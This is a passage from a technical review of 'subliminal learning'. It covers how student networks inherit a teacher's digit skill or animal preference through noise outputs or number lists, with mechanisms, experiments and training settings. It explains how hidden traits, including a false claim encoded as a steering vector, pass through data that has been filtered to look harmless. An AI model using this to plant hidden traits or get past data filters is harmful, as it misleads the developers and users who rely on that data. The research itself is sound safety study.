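| Both output layers | Weaker than with a full shared start, but recovers with enough spare outputs |
| The hidden layers and the digit output layer | Much weaker |
| The hidden layers and the spare-output layer | No better than guessing |

The results are compatible because the 9.5% comes from giving the student entirely unrelated starting weights, including those in its digit output layer. Brockers and colleagues proved that an unrelated output layer alone brings average accuracy down to guessing.

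The student never trains its digit output layer, so that layer stays random. Shuffling the layer's rows gives another layer that was just as likely to occur, so for any picture, each of the ten outputs is equally likely to be the largest. The average accuracy over many such students is therefore exactly 10%, even if their hidden layers have learned to separate the digits perfectly. An individual student can do better by chance. If its hidden layers sort the digits into ten clean groups, the random layer assigns the ten labels to them more or less at random, and two correct matches would give about 20%.

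The 9.5% therefore can't tell us whether the hidden layers have to match. The same goes for Madl's students with completely different starting weights.

According to Brockers and colleagues, a student with the teacher's digit output layer also needs similar starting weights in its hidden layers or the same spare-output layer for the transfer to work. Similar hidden layers can partly make up for a mismatched spare-output layer because the student trains that layer too. The student's hidden activations still resemble the teacher's, so matching the teacher's outputs pulls the spare-output layer back toward the teacher's version. If the hidden layers are also new, the activations lack this resemblance and the transfer fails.

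### How outputs can stand in for shared weights

It is less obvious how a student with unrelated hidden layers can learn anything useful from noise. Suppose the last hidden layer has only two units. The output for "3" is the first unit's activation, and the single spare output is the sum of both units' activations. Training raised the teacher's first unit by 1 on pictures of a 3, so the spare output also rose by 1 on those pictures.

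A student with the same output layers but new hidden layers learns to match the sum of the two units' activations. If what it learned on noise also holds for pictures of digits, its sum will be higher by 1 on pictures of a 3. The sum doesn't determine how this increase is divided between the units. The student is forced to copy only the part they share equally, 0.5 each, and its own random layers still determine the difference between them. Its output for "3" therefore goes up by 0.5, plus a random amount unrelated to the teacher. A second spare output equal to the difference between the units would fix both activations, and the student would copy the whole increase.

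If the last hidden layer has $d$ units and the network has $m$ spare outputs, where $m$ is smaller than $d$, about $m/d$ of the teacher's signal reaches the student. With ten spare outputs and 256 units, that is about 4%, which can be enough to beat guessing because the student only has to make the right digit's output the largest. With more spare outputs than units, the student generally has to match every unit's activation to match all the outputs.

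Brockers and colleagues tested this with 500 spare outputs and five million noise images. They also froze the teacher's digit output layer and the student's spare-output layer, so that both layers stayed identical across the two models. The students started with new hidden layers and never trained on digit images, but they classified 96.82% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.86% for the teachers. The paper's own appendix says that good performance requires both a similar starting point and a matching spare-output layer, but this experiment shows that the hidden layers don't need to start out similar.

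The finding is compatible with the earlier estimate that the first-order effect is about as likely to hurt as to help a student with separate weights, because that estimate assumed that all the weights were unrelated. The cross-task kernel includes both output layers. When the models share those layers, their kernels are similar on average even if their hidden layers are not, so the effect tends to be positive.

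The student's width also matters. When the hidden layers were new, students that were too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's outputs. Much wider students also failed, with substantially higher imitation loss. Brockers and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider students had fitted the training noise without learning a rule that worked on other images.

### How many outputs, and what kind of noise?

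When the student and teacher shared a starting point in Li and colleagues' network, the student's accuracy rose sharply as the number of spare outputs went from one to ten, then levelled off. Li and colleagues interpret the early plateau as a sign that reading these digits depends on only a few directions in the hidden layer. Their best students reached about 83% accuracy, and they call the remaining gap to the teacher inevitable.

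The gap is not inevitable, since Brockers and colleagues reached 96.82%. But their experiment used extra outputs, extra noise images and frozen layers, so we can't tell which of these changes closed it.

The number of noise images also matters. With one spare output and very many images, their students reached about 83% accuracy before getting worse. With only 1,000 images per pass, adding spare outputs never raised accuracy above about 29%. They conclude that extra outputs cannot make up for a shortage of images. But their standard setup uses batches of 1,000 images and five passes, which would give these students only five training steps. The low accuracy may be due to short training as much as to a lack of images.

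Li and colleagues also tried digits with shuffled pixels, which did worse than noise or real digits, and a single constant image, which did even worse or failed. The constant image did poorly because repeating one input adds no new visible directions.

The shuffled digits complicate the earlier suggestion that noise beats real digits because it is more varied. Shuffling removes the strokes that make digits alike, but it reduced transfer, possibly because it moves bright pixels to places where digits rarely have ink, so the training affects weights that matter less for reading digits. Noise covers the whole image, including where the ink usually is.

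The best kind of noise also depends on the student's design. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel contains few local patterns that reliably activate a convolutional network. Brockers and colleagues got better results by training convolutional students on smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values. Before training any students, Madl ranked conditions in a digit network almost perfectly by how much transfer they would produce.

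### When a shared start isn't enough

Students can fail even if they begin as exact copies of the untrained teacher. In a network with 128 hidden units and six spare outputs, Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate to change how far the teacher moved from the shared starting weights in a fixed amount of training. As the teacher moved further, the student's accuracy first rose, because the teacher was getting better at reading digits and its spare outputs were changing more. Beyond a certain distance, the student's accuracy fell.

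Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the linear approximation breaking down. Far from the starting point, many different weight changes can produce nearly the same spare outputs, and the student may find one that does little for digit reading. Students with entirely new hidden layers can still match the teacher if they imitate hundreds of outputs, so distance does not always prevent a match. With only six outputs, much of what the teacher learned doesn't show directly in them, so the student relies more on starting close to the teacher.

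Making the network wider can also break the transfer. Brockers and colleagues gave the teacher and student identical starting weights and varied the width of the hidden layer that feeds the outputs. As the layer widened, the teacher's accuracy soon levelled off at a high value, while the student's improved at first and then collapsed in very wide networks.

Most of the loss of accuracy in wider networks came from changes to the student's spare-output layer. This layer starts out the same as the teacher's and should stay that way, but each noise image pushes it slightly in irrelevant directions, and a wider hidden layer has more of these directions. In a wide enough network, the accumulated error rotates the layer away from the teacher's, and the student then learns a distorted version of the teacher's activations. Freezing this layer made accuracy fall much more slowly with width.

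The teacher's digit output layer can drift too. The student keeps the starting version of that layer, so it can use the teacher's hidden activations only if the teacher's layer still points in roughly the same directions after training. It usually does in networks of moderate width. The hidden activations for each digit move toward the row of weights for that digit, and the row mostly grows longer without turning. In very wide networks, random errors also turn the row, but this did less harm than the drift of the spare-output layer.

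Some decline remained even with both output layers frozen. This is at least consistent with the infinite-width theory, in which training one output does not affect the others, but Brockers and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Task difficulty also matters. When the researchers replaced the ten digits with sets of handwritten characters containing more and more classes, the student's accuracy fell faster than the teacher's. To tell more classes apart, the student needs a more accurate copy of the hidden activations, and 50 spare outputs provided limited information about them.

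### Is a preference copied in the same way?

Brockers and colleagues suggest how their account might extend to language models. In the vocabulary layer, the rows for number tokens would act as the spare outputs and the rows for animal names as the digit outputs. A student could then inherit a preference without sharing the teacher's hidden layers, provided their vocabulary layers were compatible. They did not test this, and they note that a language model doesn't separate its outputs as cleanly as their network does.

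Blank and colleagues found a reason to doubt that the mechanism is the same in digit networks as in language models. They attribute the transfer of preferences in language models mainly to a steering vector that the student learns to add to its activations. The closest equivalent in a digit network is a change to the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input regardless of the image. When they trained only the student's biases, its accuracy stayed near 10%. Training the whole network worked even with plain gradient descent, which had failed to transfer a preference in their language models.

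The traits themselves may explain part of the difference. A model that likes cats can give the same answer to every question about its favourite animal, so one constant push toward "cat" could be enough. Reading digits requires a different answer for each kind of picture, which a constant push is poorly suited to produce. The digit experiment shows that a skill can pass through unrelated outputs, but it may be a poor model of how a simple preference passes through them. Blank and colleagues leave the mechanism in digit networks to future work.

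## How can number sequences carry a preference in a language model?

A preference for cats may require only a constant push toward the word "cat", but a student model trained on number lists never has to predict that word. Something must connect the numbers to cats, and researchers have looked for it in particular numbers, particular positions in the lists, and a direction inside the model.

The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes. When a similar student learns to write those numbers, its internal activations shift in a direction that also increases its preference for the animal. Researchers still dispute how much of the effect a single direction can explain.

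### Entangled tokens

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the connection lies in the model's last layer. A language model computes every token's score from its final activations, a list $h$ of a few thousand numbers. The score of token $a$ is the inner product $u_a \cdot h$, where $u_a$ is the token's row of weights in the vocabulary layer. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many more than there are numbers in $h$, so their rows can't all be at right angles to one another.

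Suppose there are only two activations, the row for "owl" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "087" is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to $h$ raises the score for "owl" by 1 and for "087" by 0.6. Adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the score for "087" by 1 and for "owl" by 0.6. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. On their account, a teacher told to love owls writes "087" more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to say "owl". The one-step theorem relies on the same symmetry, but here the link is only in the vocabulary layer.

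To find entangled numbers, researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number tokens with the highest probability. Then, without any training, they reversed the test by telling the model to love a number. With 087, "owl" rose from a probability of about 1% to become one of the model's five most likely answers. With 23, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning in the original experiments, and the two methods succeeded or failed on several of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in the lists written by the teacher that loved that animal.

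The prompting result shows that numbers and animals are linked, but not that the link is in the vocabulary layer, because a number in a prompt affects the answer through all of the model's layers.

Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues also tried excluding unlikely tokens when the teacher generated its lists. When they excluded tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens evidently carry only part of the signal.

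According to Blank and colleagues, Simon Schrodi and colleagues then tested the idea by excluding entangled tokens from the training data, and students still acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues add that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. If training had raised the score for "cat" in every context, that answer should have become more common too.

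Tang and colleagues similarly found that the probability their students gave to the teacher's animal rose by 0.29 to 0.47 on questions about favourite animals but by only 0.018 on unrelated ones, such as sums. This is weak evidence that the push toward the animal depends on the question, because a constant push could produce much the same pattern. For example, multiplying the odds of "dog" by 100 raises a probability of 1% to about 50%, but raises one in a million to only one in ten thousand.

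### Positions where teachers would disagree

Schrodi and colleagues proposed that divergence tokens carry the preference signal. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) describe these in *Subliminal Steering* as positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. The request and the preceding numbers largely determine what comes next at most positions, but at a few, several continuations are about equally likely and a slight bias can decide between them. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues found that a small fraction of tokens in the data supplied most of the signal.

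The mathematics of distillation makes it unsurprising that number sequences can carry a preference. With hard labels, the average gradient at each position depends on the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The student learns almost nothing about the teacher's instruction from a position where both models give "7" a probability of 98%, but it learns something where the instruction has raised the teacher's probability of "7" from 45% to 55%.

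But this explains only where the student can learn about the difference between the two models. It doesn't explain why learning to prefer "7" at certain positions should make the student like cats, which is Blank and colleagues' objection.

### A direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues suggest that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector. Let $h(c, x)$ be the original model's activations at some layer when it reads instruction $c$ followed by number request $x$. The average effect of the cat instruction is

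$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{avg}_x\,\big[h(\text{cat}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big].$$

Training changes the student's activations too. With a neutral instruction in both models, the average change is

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{avg}_x\,\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big].$$

During the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily for every trait tracked. It stayed near 0.1 for control students.

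Two vectors can point in the same direction without causing transfer, so the researchers also tested whether removing each vector prevents transfer and whether adding it is enough to produce transfer.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the teacher's cat instruction, but remove $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while it writes the lists | Students acquire almost none of the preference |
| Drop the instruction and add $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the model writes the lists | Students acquire the preference well above the original model's rate |
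| Add $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model, with no training | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Reset the trained student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model's values | More than half of the trait-related behaviour disappears |

The results were similar for teachers that had acquired the preference by fine-tuning, although their students acquired less of it, naming cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80%.

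These are good causal tests, but describing them as tests of "a single vector" is somewhat generous. The researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each test. For Qwen, they used the teacher's vector from layer 23 to show that it was enough to produce the preference and the one from layer 20 to show that it was needed, and they removed the layer-20 vector at every layer. They also report that, for Qwen, adding $v_{\text{student}}$ doesn't fully reproduce the students' liking for cats, and removing it doesn't fully eliminate that liking.

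They also measured the original model's loss on the cat teacher's number lists, with and without the instruction. Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ in place of the instruction closed only about 32% of the gap between the two losses. So the vector did not account for most of the instruction's effect on the numbers, at least at the position and strength they used.

The vector helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how often Qwen named an animal when they added its vector and how often a trained student named it. Adding the vector for raccoon, rabbit, giraffe or frog never made Qwen name that animal, and none of these preferences transferred. The peacock vector worked well, but students had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though they had after ten.

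### How this extends the theorem to prompted teachers

The one-step theorem guarantees nothing for a prompted teacher, because prompting doesn't change the teacher's weights and its displacement is therefore zero. But a version of the proof applies if the instruction acts like a steering vector. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to a layer is the same as changing a set of weights from zero to $v$, so the teacher's displacement is then $v$.

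Let $G(x)$ be the table of how much each next-token score changes when each activation at that layer changes slightly. For a small $v$, the teacher's scores differ from the original model's by $G(x)\,v$. A student that trains an added vector to match those scores under squared error takes a first step of

$$s = \eta\;\text{avg}_x\,G(x)^\top G(x)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \cdot s = \eta\;\text{avg}_x\,\big|G(x)\,v\big|^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

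This is the earlier proof with $G$ in place of the Jacobian and $v$ in place of $D$. It fits another finding by Blank and colleagues, that the gradient from the cat teacher's lists had a small but consistent component along $v_{\text{teacher}}$ compared with control lists.

In practice, students are usually trained with LoRA instead of a single added vector, but even a rank-1 LoRA update can approximate adding a vector $v$. If $m$ is the average input to a layer, the weight change $v\,m^\top / |m|^2$ maps $m$ to $v$, so it adds roughly $v$ to the layer's output whenever the input is close to $m$.

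The proof doesn't require $v$ to mean anything. Blank and colleagues tested this by having teachers write number lists with random vectors added to their activations. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The students acquired no recognisable trait, because those vectors don't recognisably change a model's answers. A preference passes to the student only if its vector changes both the numbers the teacher writes and the answers the student gives about animals.

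The argument covers only small vectors and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used fairly strong vectors and mostly Adam. More importantly, it applies to a prompted teacher only to the extent that a vector can reproduce the effect of the instruction.

### Does an instruction really behave like a vector?

There is strong evidence that number lists can pass on a vector that was added to the teacher's activations. Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector to make a model produce a chosen word or sentence, then added it over a range of layers while the model wrote number lists. The activations of students trained on those lists shifted along the same vector. When the researchers moved the start of the range to later layers, the largest shift in the student also moved later. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction.

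The researchers could also recover the vector from the numbers. They froze the original model and trained only a vector, along with its strength and the range of layers it applied to, to predict 10,000 of the teacher's lists. The trained vector closely matched the teacher's. In one case, the teacher's vector encoded the false sentence "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". When the recovered vector was added to the original model, the model repeated that sentence in answer to neutral questions such as "Who are you?"

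The same method failed in preliminary tests on lists from prompted teachers. This failure may mean little by itself, because prompted teachers passed on their preferences clearly in only one of the four models Morgulis and Hewitt studied.

Hadley and Gultepe's results are harder for Blank and colleagues to explain. Their prompted teachers transferred animal preferences, almost completely in Llama. But a single vector trained on the same lists, with the model frozen, produced no reliable preference. When the lists came from teachers with an added vector, training a single vector worked better than LoRA.

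They had also found that students of prompted teachers develop no close copy of a cat vector, but this is weaker evidence. They built their vector by asking the model to "Tell me about" cats and subtracting the average over 55 animals, which gives a direction for the topic of cats. Blank and colleagues' vector measures how an instruction to love cats affects the model while it writes numbers. The two vectors may differ considerably.

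The failure to train a vector is harder to reconcile with the intervention tests, though one untested explanation could make them compatible. Training a vector from scratch finds the single direction that best predicts the numbers. If the cat direction accounts for only a third of the instruction's effect on the numbers, the best single vector could point mostly in other directions. A LoRA student can learn several changes at once, and one of them may be the cat direction.

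Tang and colleagues question the theory's claim to predict transfer. They fine-tuned 102 copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to prefer dogs, using different training settings. For each of these teachers, they measured how strongly it preferred dogs, how well its vector steered the original model toward dogs, and how much of the preference its students acquired. The rank correlation between steering and transfer was 0.80, close to Blank and colleagues' figure. The teacher's own preference correlated slightly more strongly with transfer, at 0.86. After controlling for that preference, the researchers found that the link between steering and transfer disappeared (partial correlation −0.1).

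So for these teachers, measuring the vector's effect adds nothing to asking the teacher about its favourite animal. This doesn't refute the steering-vector explanation, because controlling for the teacher's preference would remove the link even if the vector caused both the preference and the transfer. The two studies also differ in design, since Tang and colleagues compared teachers with the same favourite animal, while Blank and colleagues compared 16 animals with the same kind of instruction. Blank and colleagues report no control for teacher preference, so some of their 0.75 may come from instructions that worked better for some animals than for others.

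### Accidental links in the weights

This doesn't explain why a cat direction should affect numbers. The link could be a meaningful association or an accident of the weights. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added a small amount of random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise would weaken transfer if it depended on meaningful links, because the noise would obscure them, but strengthen transfer if it depended on accidental links, because the noise would create more of them.

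Adding noise to the weights strengthened transfer. The average rise in preference for the target animal was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. The noise was 10% of the typical spread of the weights in Gemma and 15% in Llama, and by itself it barely changed the models' favourite animals.

The linear theory suggests why random links would help. A link of strength $m$ between a number and an animal acts once in the teacher and again in the student, so its total effect is proportional to $m^2$. Add a random amount $n$ that averages zero, and the average effect becomes

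$$\text{avg}\,(m + n)^2 = m^2 + \text{avg}\,n^2.$$

The random part helps on average, whether it is positive or negative, because both models share it. If the teacher and student had separate noise, $n_1$ and $n_2$, the average of $(m + n_1)(m + n_2)$ would be $m^2$, and the gain from the random part should disappear.

Hadley and Gultepe did not run that version, and they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't prove that accidental links drive the effect in undamaged models. Noise might also help simply by making the teacher less certain about the next number, which would create more positions where the instruction can change the choice.

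### How much do number frequencies carry?

A teacher's preference could make certain numbers more common across all its lists, or it could change which numbers the teacher picks in response to a given request. Tang and colleagues separated these two effects by building lists that kept only the first.

1. They took the first number from each of a teacher's 10,000 completions and counted how often each number occurred.
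2. They took completions that the original model had written and replaced every number with a random draw according to those counts.
3. They trained students on the resulting lists, in which no number depends on the request or on the numbers before it.

Across three versions of Pythia-160M and four animals, these students acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced. With the dog teachers of the original Pythia-160M, the average probability of "dog" was 0.73 after training on the real lists, 0.46 after the synthetic ones and 0.01 in the controls, so the synthetic lists produced about 62% of the transfer. The effect depended on which numbers were favoured. When the researchers kept the same uneven frequencies but reassigned them among numbers of equal length, transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six tests.

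In four OLMo models with about a billion weights each, synthetic lists preserved only 5% to 36% of a preference for elephants. Tang and colleagues describe earlier experiments on the chat models GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, in which shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its lists also sharply reduced transfer, even though each number appeared as often as before.

The figures for Pythia are high partly because the teachers had learned to stop early. Their real lists averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers, which left little room for patterns within a list. The synthetic lists contained about ten numbers, so the students also saw many more draws from the teacher's frequencies. When Tang and colleagues cut the synthetic lists to a single number, the share retained for dogs fell from 62% to 29%. With twelve other teachers that wrote somewhat longer lists, even the full synthetic lists preserved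 only 11% on average.

Short lists can't be the whole explanation, because the strong OLMo teachers also mostly wrote one number at a time. But the experiments with longer lists and chat models suggest that most of the signal in the standard number-sequence experiment depends on context.

In another test that supports this, Tang and colleagues removed the example numbers from the requests in the students' training data and left the teachers' answers unchanged. After ten passes through the data, the probability of "dog" had risen by an average of 0.13, compared with 0.28 when the students saw the full requests. The teachers' choices were more informative when the students could also see the numbers that had prompted them.

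### Requests that leave the teacher more freedom

If the signal lies in choices that the instruction can influence, requests with many acceptable answers should transmit more of it. Li and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats three kinds of request: to continue a number list, to respond briefly to a string of random English nouns (which they call gibberish), or to answer a medical question. Students trained on the number lists named cats in 90.8% of their answers, compared with 63.1% for the gibberish, 34.3% for the medical questions and 3.2% for the original model.

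Li and colleagues take this as support for their kernel theory, in which varied inputs activate more of the weights that also affect answers about animals. Divergence tokens explain the order equally well, since a love of cats can do little to change the wording of an answer to a factual question about pneumonia. Repetition may be a simpler explanation, because the medical requests came from only 30 questions, and thousands of answers to them may give the student few new directions to learn from.

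The text conditions also had a weak filter, which removed answers containing "cat" or "cats" but not those containing words such as "kitten". Some of the 63.1% and 34.3% may therefore come from answers that openly displayed the trait. Correcting for this would widen the number lists' lead.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's final activations on number lists, but only at a few randomly chosen positions out of 3,584. Students still named cats in 50% to 63% of their answers when they matched two to five positions, but in about 6% when they matched one. A broad shift in one direction could produce this result, because almost any small set of activations would reflect some of it. However, these students learned from the teacher's activations, which contain much more information than a list of numbers.

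### A simpler route through soft labels

With soft labels, a preference can also reach the student through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which is why transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss. Their teacher that preferred bears had bear-related tokens among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. In the filtered text, by contrast, a second model found a reference to the target animal in only 0.29% of passages, compared with 0.09% for control students.

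The test's loss covered only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, and the researchers removed 43 tokens from it, all spellings of animal names. Other words related to bears were not removed, so they may account for some of the transfer that remained between copies of the same model.

This route is closed in the number-sequence experiment, where the student sees only the numbers the teacher sampled.

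### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. An instruction about cats can change a teacher's numbers through accidental links in its weights. The changes will show most at positions where two or more numbers were almost equally likely to come next, which are the divergence tokens. If the same numbers become more likely at many such positions, their overall frequencies change too. A student can learn these choices partly by shifting its activations along the teacher's cat direction, which then affects its answers about animals.

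Token entanglement is one kind of accidental link in this process, located in the vocabulary layer. It may explain some of the transfer but not all of it, because transfer still occurs without the entangled tokens.

Blank and colleagues' interventions suggest that one direction carries most of a prompted preference, but Hadley and Gultepe could not learn such a direction from a prompted teacher's lists. These results conflict, though the two studies used different models, layers and ways of building the vector. A useful next experiment would be to train a vector on prompted lists in Blank and colleagues' setup, compare it with $v_{\text{teacher}}$, and check whether adding it makes the model prefer cats.

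## Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

Whether a given dataset passes on a trait can depend on how the student is trained, but transfer is not limited to one training recipe. Most of the language-model students described so far trained with LoRA and the Adam optimiser, often on only 10,000 number lists. Nief and colleagues argue, with substantial evidence, that transfer needs that combination and so may be a quirk of one recipe. Later experiments found transfer under full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and under plain gradient descent, though it often took far more data or a much larger learning rate.

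### The case for an artifact

Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the student's adapter from 1 to 512 and kept the other training settings fixed. Transfer rose with rank and then fell. Students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf in 1.0% of their answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 128 for eagles. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with this method in Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

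This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers robustly encode a preference, because a student that can change all its weights should be able to learn anything an adapter can. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can match the teacher's numbers in several ways, some of which also change its answers about animals, and that it learns one of those only at some adapter ranks.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students above had Qwen's default prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud...") in both training and testing. When the researchers tested the rank-32 wolf student with an empty prompt, its rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. That is still above 8.9%, but students trained under a ChatGPT prompt also scored 11% to 13% with an empty prompt, so the remaining difference probably comes from the empty prompt itself rather than from leftover transfer.

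To find out why the prompt matters, the researchers switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference remained when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and little remained when it was active everywhere else. The student had learned to process "Qwen" differently, which affected whatever came next, whether a list of numbers or a question about animals.

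The kernel theory makes this less surprising, because a shared prompt increases the overlap between the training and test inputs. Full fine-tuning could produce the same dependence on the prompt, so this result is not evidence that LoRA causes transfer. A matching prompt also does not guarantee transfer. With a ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, wolf students reached 97.9%, but cat students never exceeded 1.3%.

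The way researchers test a student can also hide a trait. Owl students at rank 1 named the owl in 0.6% of answers when the default prompt was in its usual place, but in 33.7% when the same words were at the start of the user's message. Some of that rise could come from moving the prompt, which may also change an untrained model's answers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mention their teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

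Sampling can also hide a trait, because it usually excludes very unlikely words. In an earlier post by Feng, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (July 2026), a fully fine-tuned student's probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start of training, but its sampled answers almost never named a cat for the first thousand steps.

### One learning rate for every rank

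Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, which puts low ranks at a disadvantage. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss for one full table of weights. At first, only changes to $B$ affect LoRA's addition, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^\top$, and one plain gradient step therefore changes the full table by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\Big(\frac{\alpha}{r}\Big)^2\, G\,A^\top A.$$

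Nief and colleagues set $\alpha = r$, so the factor in brackets is 1. $A$ starts with random entries, and $A^\top A$ is a sum of $r$ random terms, so its average size is proportional to $r$. At the same learning rate, the first step at rank 2 is on average a sixteenth as large as at rank 32. Adam takes a different step, but the effect of that step also grows with rank.

Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in transfer at the shared learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily up to rank 256 for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. So the shared learning rate caused the weak transfer that Nief and colleagues saw at low ranks, but it did not explain the weak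 transfer at high ranks for datasets of this size.

Tuning also changed which animal preferences transferred. At rank 1, preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly to Qwen students, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. Blank and colleagues had found no transfer for either animal and attributed this to ineffective steering vectors. At least some traits that seemed impossible to transfer evidently needed different training settings.

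At each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, after excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. A developer who didn't know about the trait would more likely choose the rate that gave the best predictions on held-out number lists. When the researchers did that, the cat and dolphin traits still transferred best at low ranks, but the owl and dog traits transferred little at any rank. The results from choosing the rate with the strongest trait therefore show that transfer is possible at a given rank, but are weaker evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

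### More lists, or a tighter constraint

With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students at every rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired it strongly, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. A fully fine-tuned student needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. These results are the most direct evidence against the claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact.

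Repetition did not make up for having fewer distinct lists. High-rank students that trained on the same 10,000 lists 40 times had a weaker preference than students that saw 25,800 lists twice. The students with 10,000 lists memorised them within a few passes and stopped getting better at predicting new ones.

A rough calculation suggests why repeating lists is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Each list gives the student a small push from the teacher's preference and a larger random push from the particular numbers the teacher sampled. Over $n$ different lists, the consistent pushes add up in proportion to $n$, but the random ones only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Using a hundred times as many different lists improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold, whereas repeating the same lists doesn't improve it, because the noise is repeated along with the signal.

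According to Feng's post, Blank and colleagues generated their roughly 30,000 completions from a single random seed, which made the lists less varied. The first numbers in the lists varied about as much as an even draw from 100 numbers, compared with nearly 800 in freshly generated data. This lack of variety may have made their negative results more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation, since high ranks also did poorly on 10,000 fresh lists.

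Feng and colleagues argue that low rank helps because it regularises the student, favouring simple changes over ones that memorise the data. If so, other kinds of regularisation should help high-rank students too. They tested this with a penalty that shrank the adapter's weights slightly after every step. A rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists named the cat in 0% of answers without the penalty and 78% with it. The penalised student's weight change was also much simpler, with nearly all of it in one or two directions per table.

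So a large adapter can acquire the preference from a small dataset if something stops it from fitting the noise. But the weight change doesn't have to be simple. After training on a million lists, a fully fine-tuned owl student named the owl in 86% of answers, although its weight change was spread over many hundreds of directions.

The best rank may depend on the trait's complexity. When Feng and colleagues repeated the digit-classifier experiment with LoRA students, accuracy rose until about rank 16, perhaps because distinguishing ten digits takes more directions than preferring one animal. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name, and students picked up that habit best at ranks 3 to 8. The researchers caution that this teacher was itself a rank-8 adapter, so the best student rank could reflect the teacher's rank instead of the trait's complexity.

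Rank also mattered little in a model that reads both text and images. Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL students on 100,000 lists for six traits. Training multiplied the probability of the teacher's favourite answer by an average of about 48 at rank 8 and about 31 at rank 256, and the probability rose in all 12 students at each rank. This fits the finding that more data makes rank less important, although a probability is also a more sensitive measure than a count of sampled answers.

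### Why plain gradient descent can fail

Blank and colleagues traced the failure of plain gradient descent in their tests to a small fraction of adapter weights. The gradients on these weights are so large that they dominate each step, leaving the weak push toward the teacher's preference with little effect, whereas Adam scales them down.

To test this, they ran Adam for one pass, recorded how it scaled each weight's gradient, and trained a new student by gradient descent with those scales held fixed. They then simplified the scales by freezing the 10% of weights whose gradients Adam had scaled down most and giving the rest a single scale. The preference still transferred, although the remaining weights were effectively training by plain gradient descent. Transfer therefore doesn't require Adam's constant adjustments, and it can be enough to keep outsized gradients from dominating the updates.

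The linear theory, in which a student copies weak directions slowly, offers a similar explanation. The strongest directions limit how large the learning rate can be without making training unstable. A student can therefore reach a low loss on the numbers after hardly moving along a weak direction that affects its answers about animals. If this explanation is right, plain gradient descent copies the weak direction slowly, and a larger step or a longer run should help.

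Other groups did get it to work, generally with much larger learning rates. Morgulis and Hewitt used a rate of 0.3 for Qwen, 1,500 times their rate for Adam. In separate runs with Adam, they also found transfer under full fine-tuning. Their steered teachers seem to leave a clearer signal in the lists than prompted ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated that setup, 10,000 lists were enough to produce transfer under full fine-tuning, and transfer was about equal at every LoRA rank.

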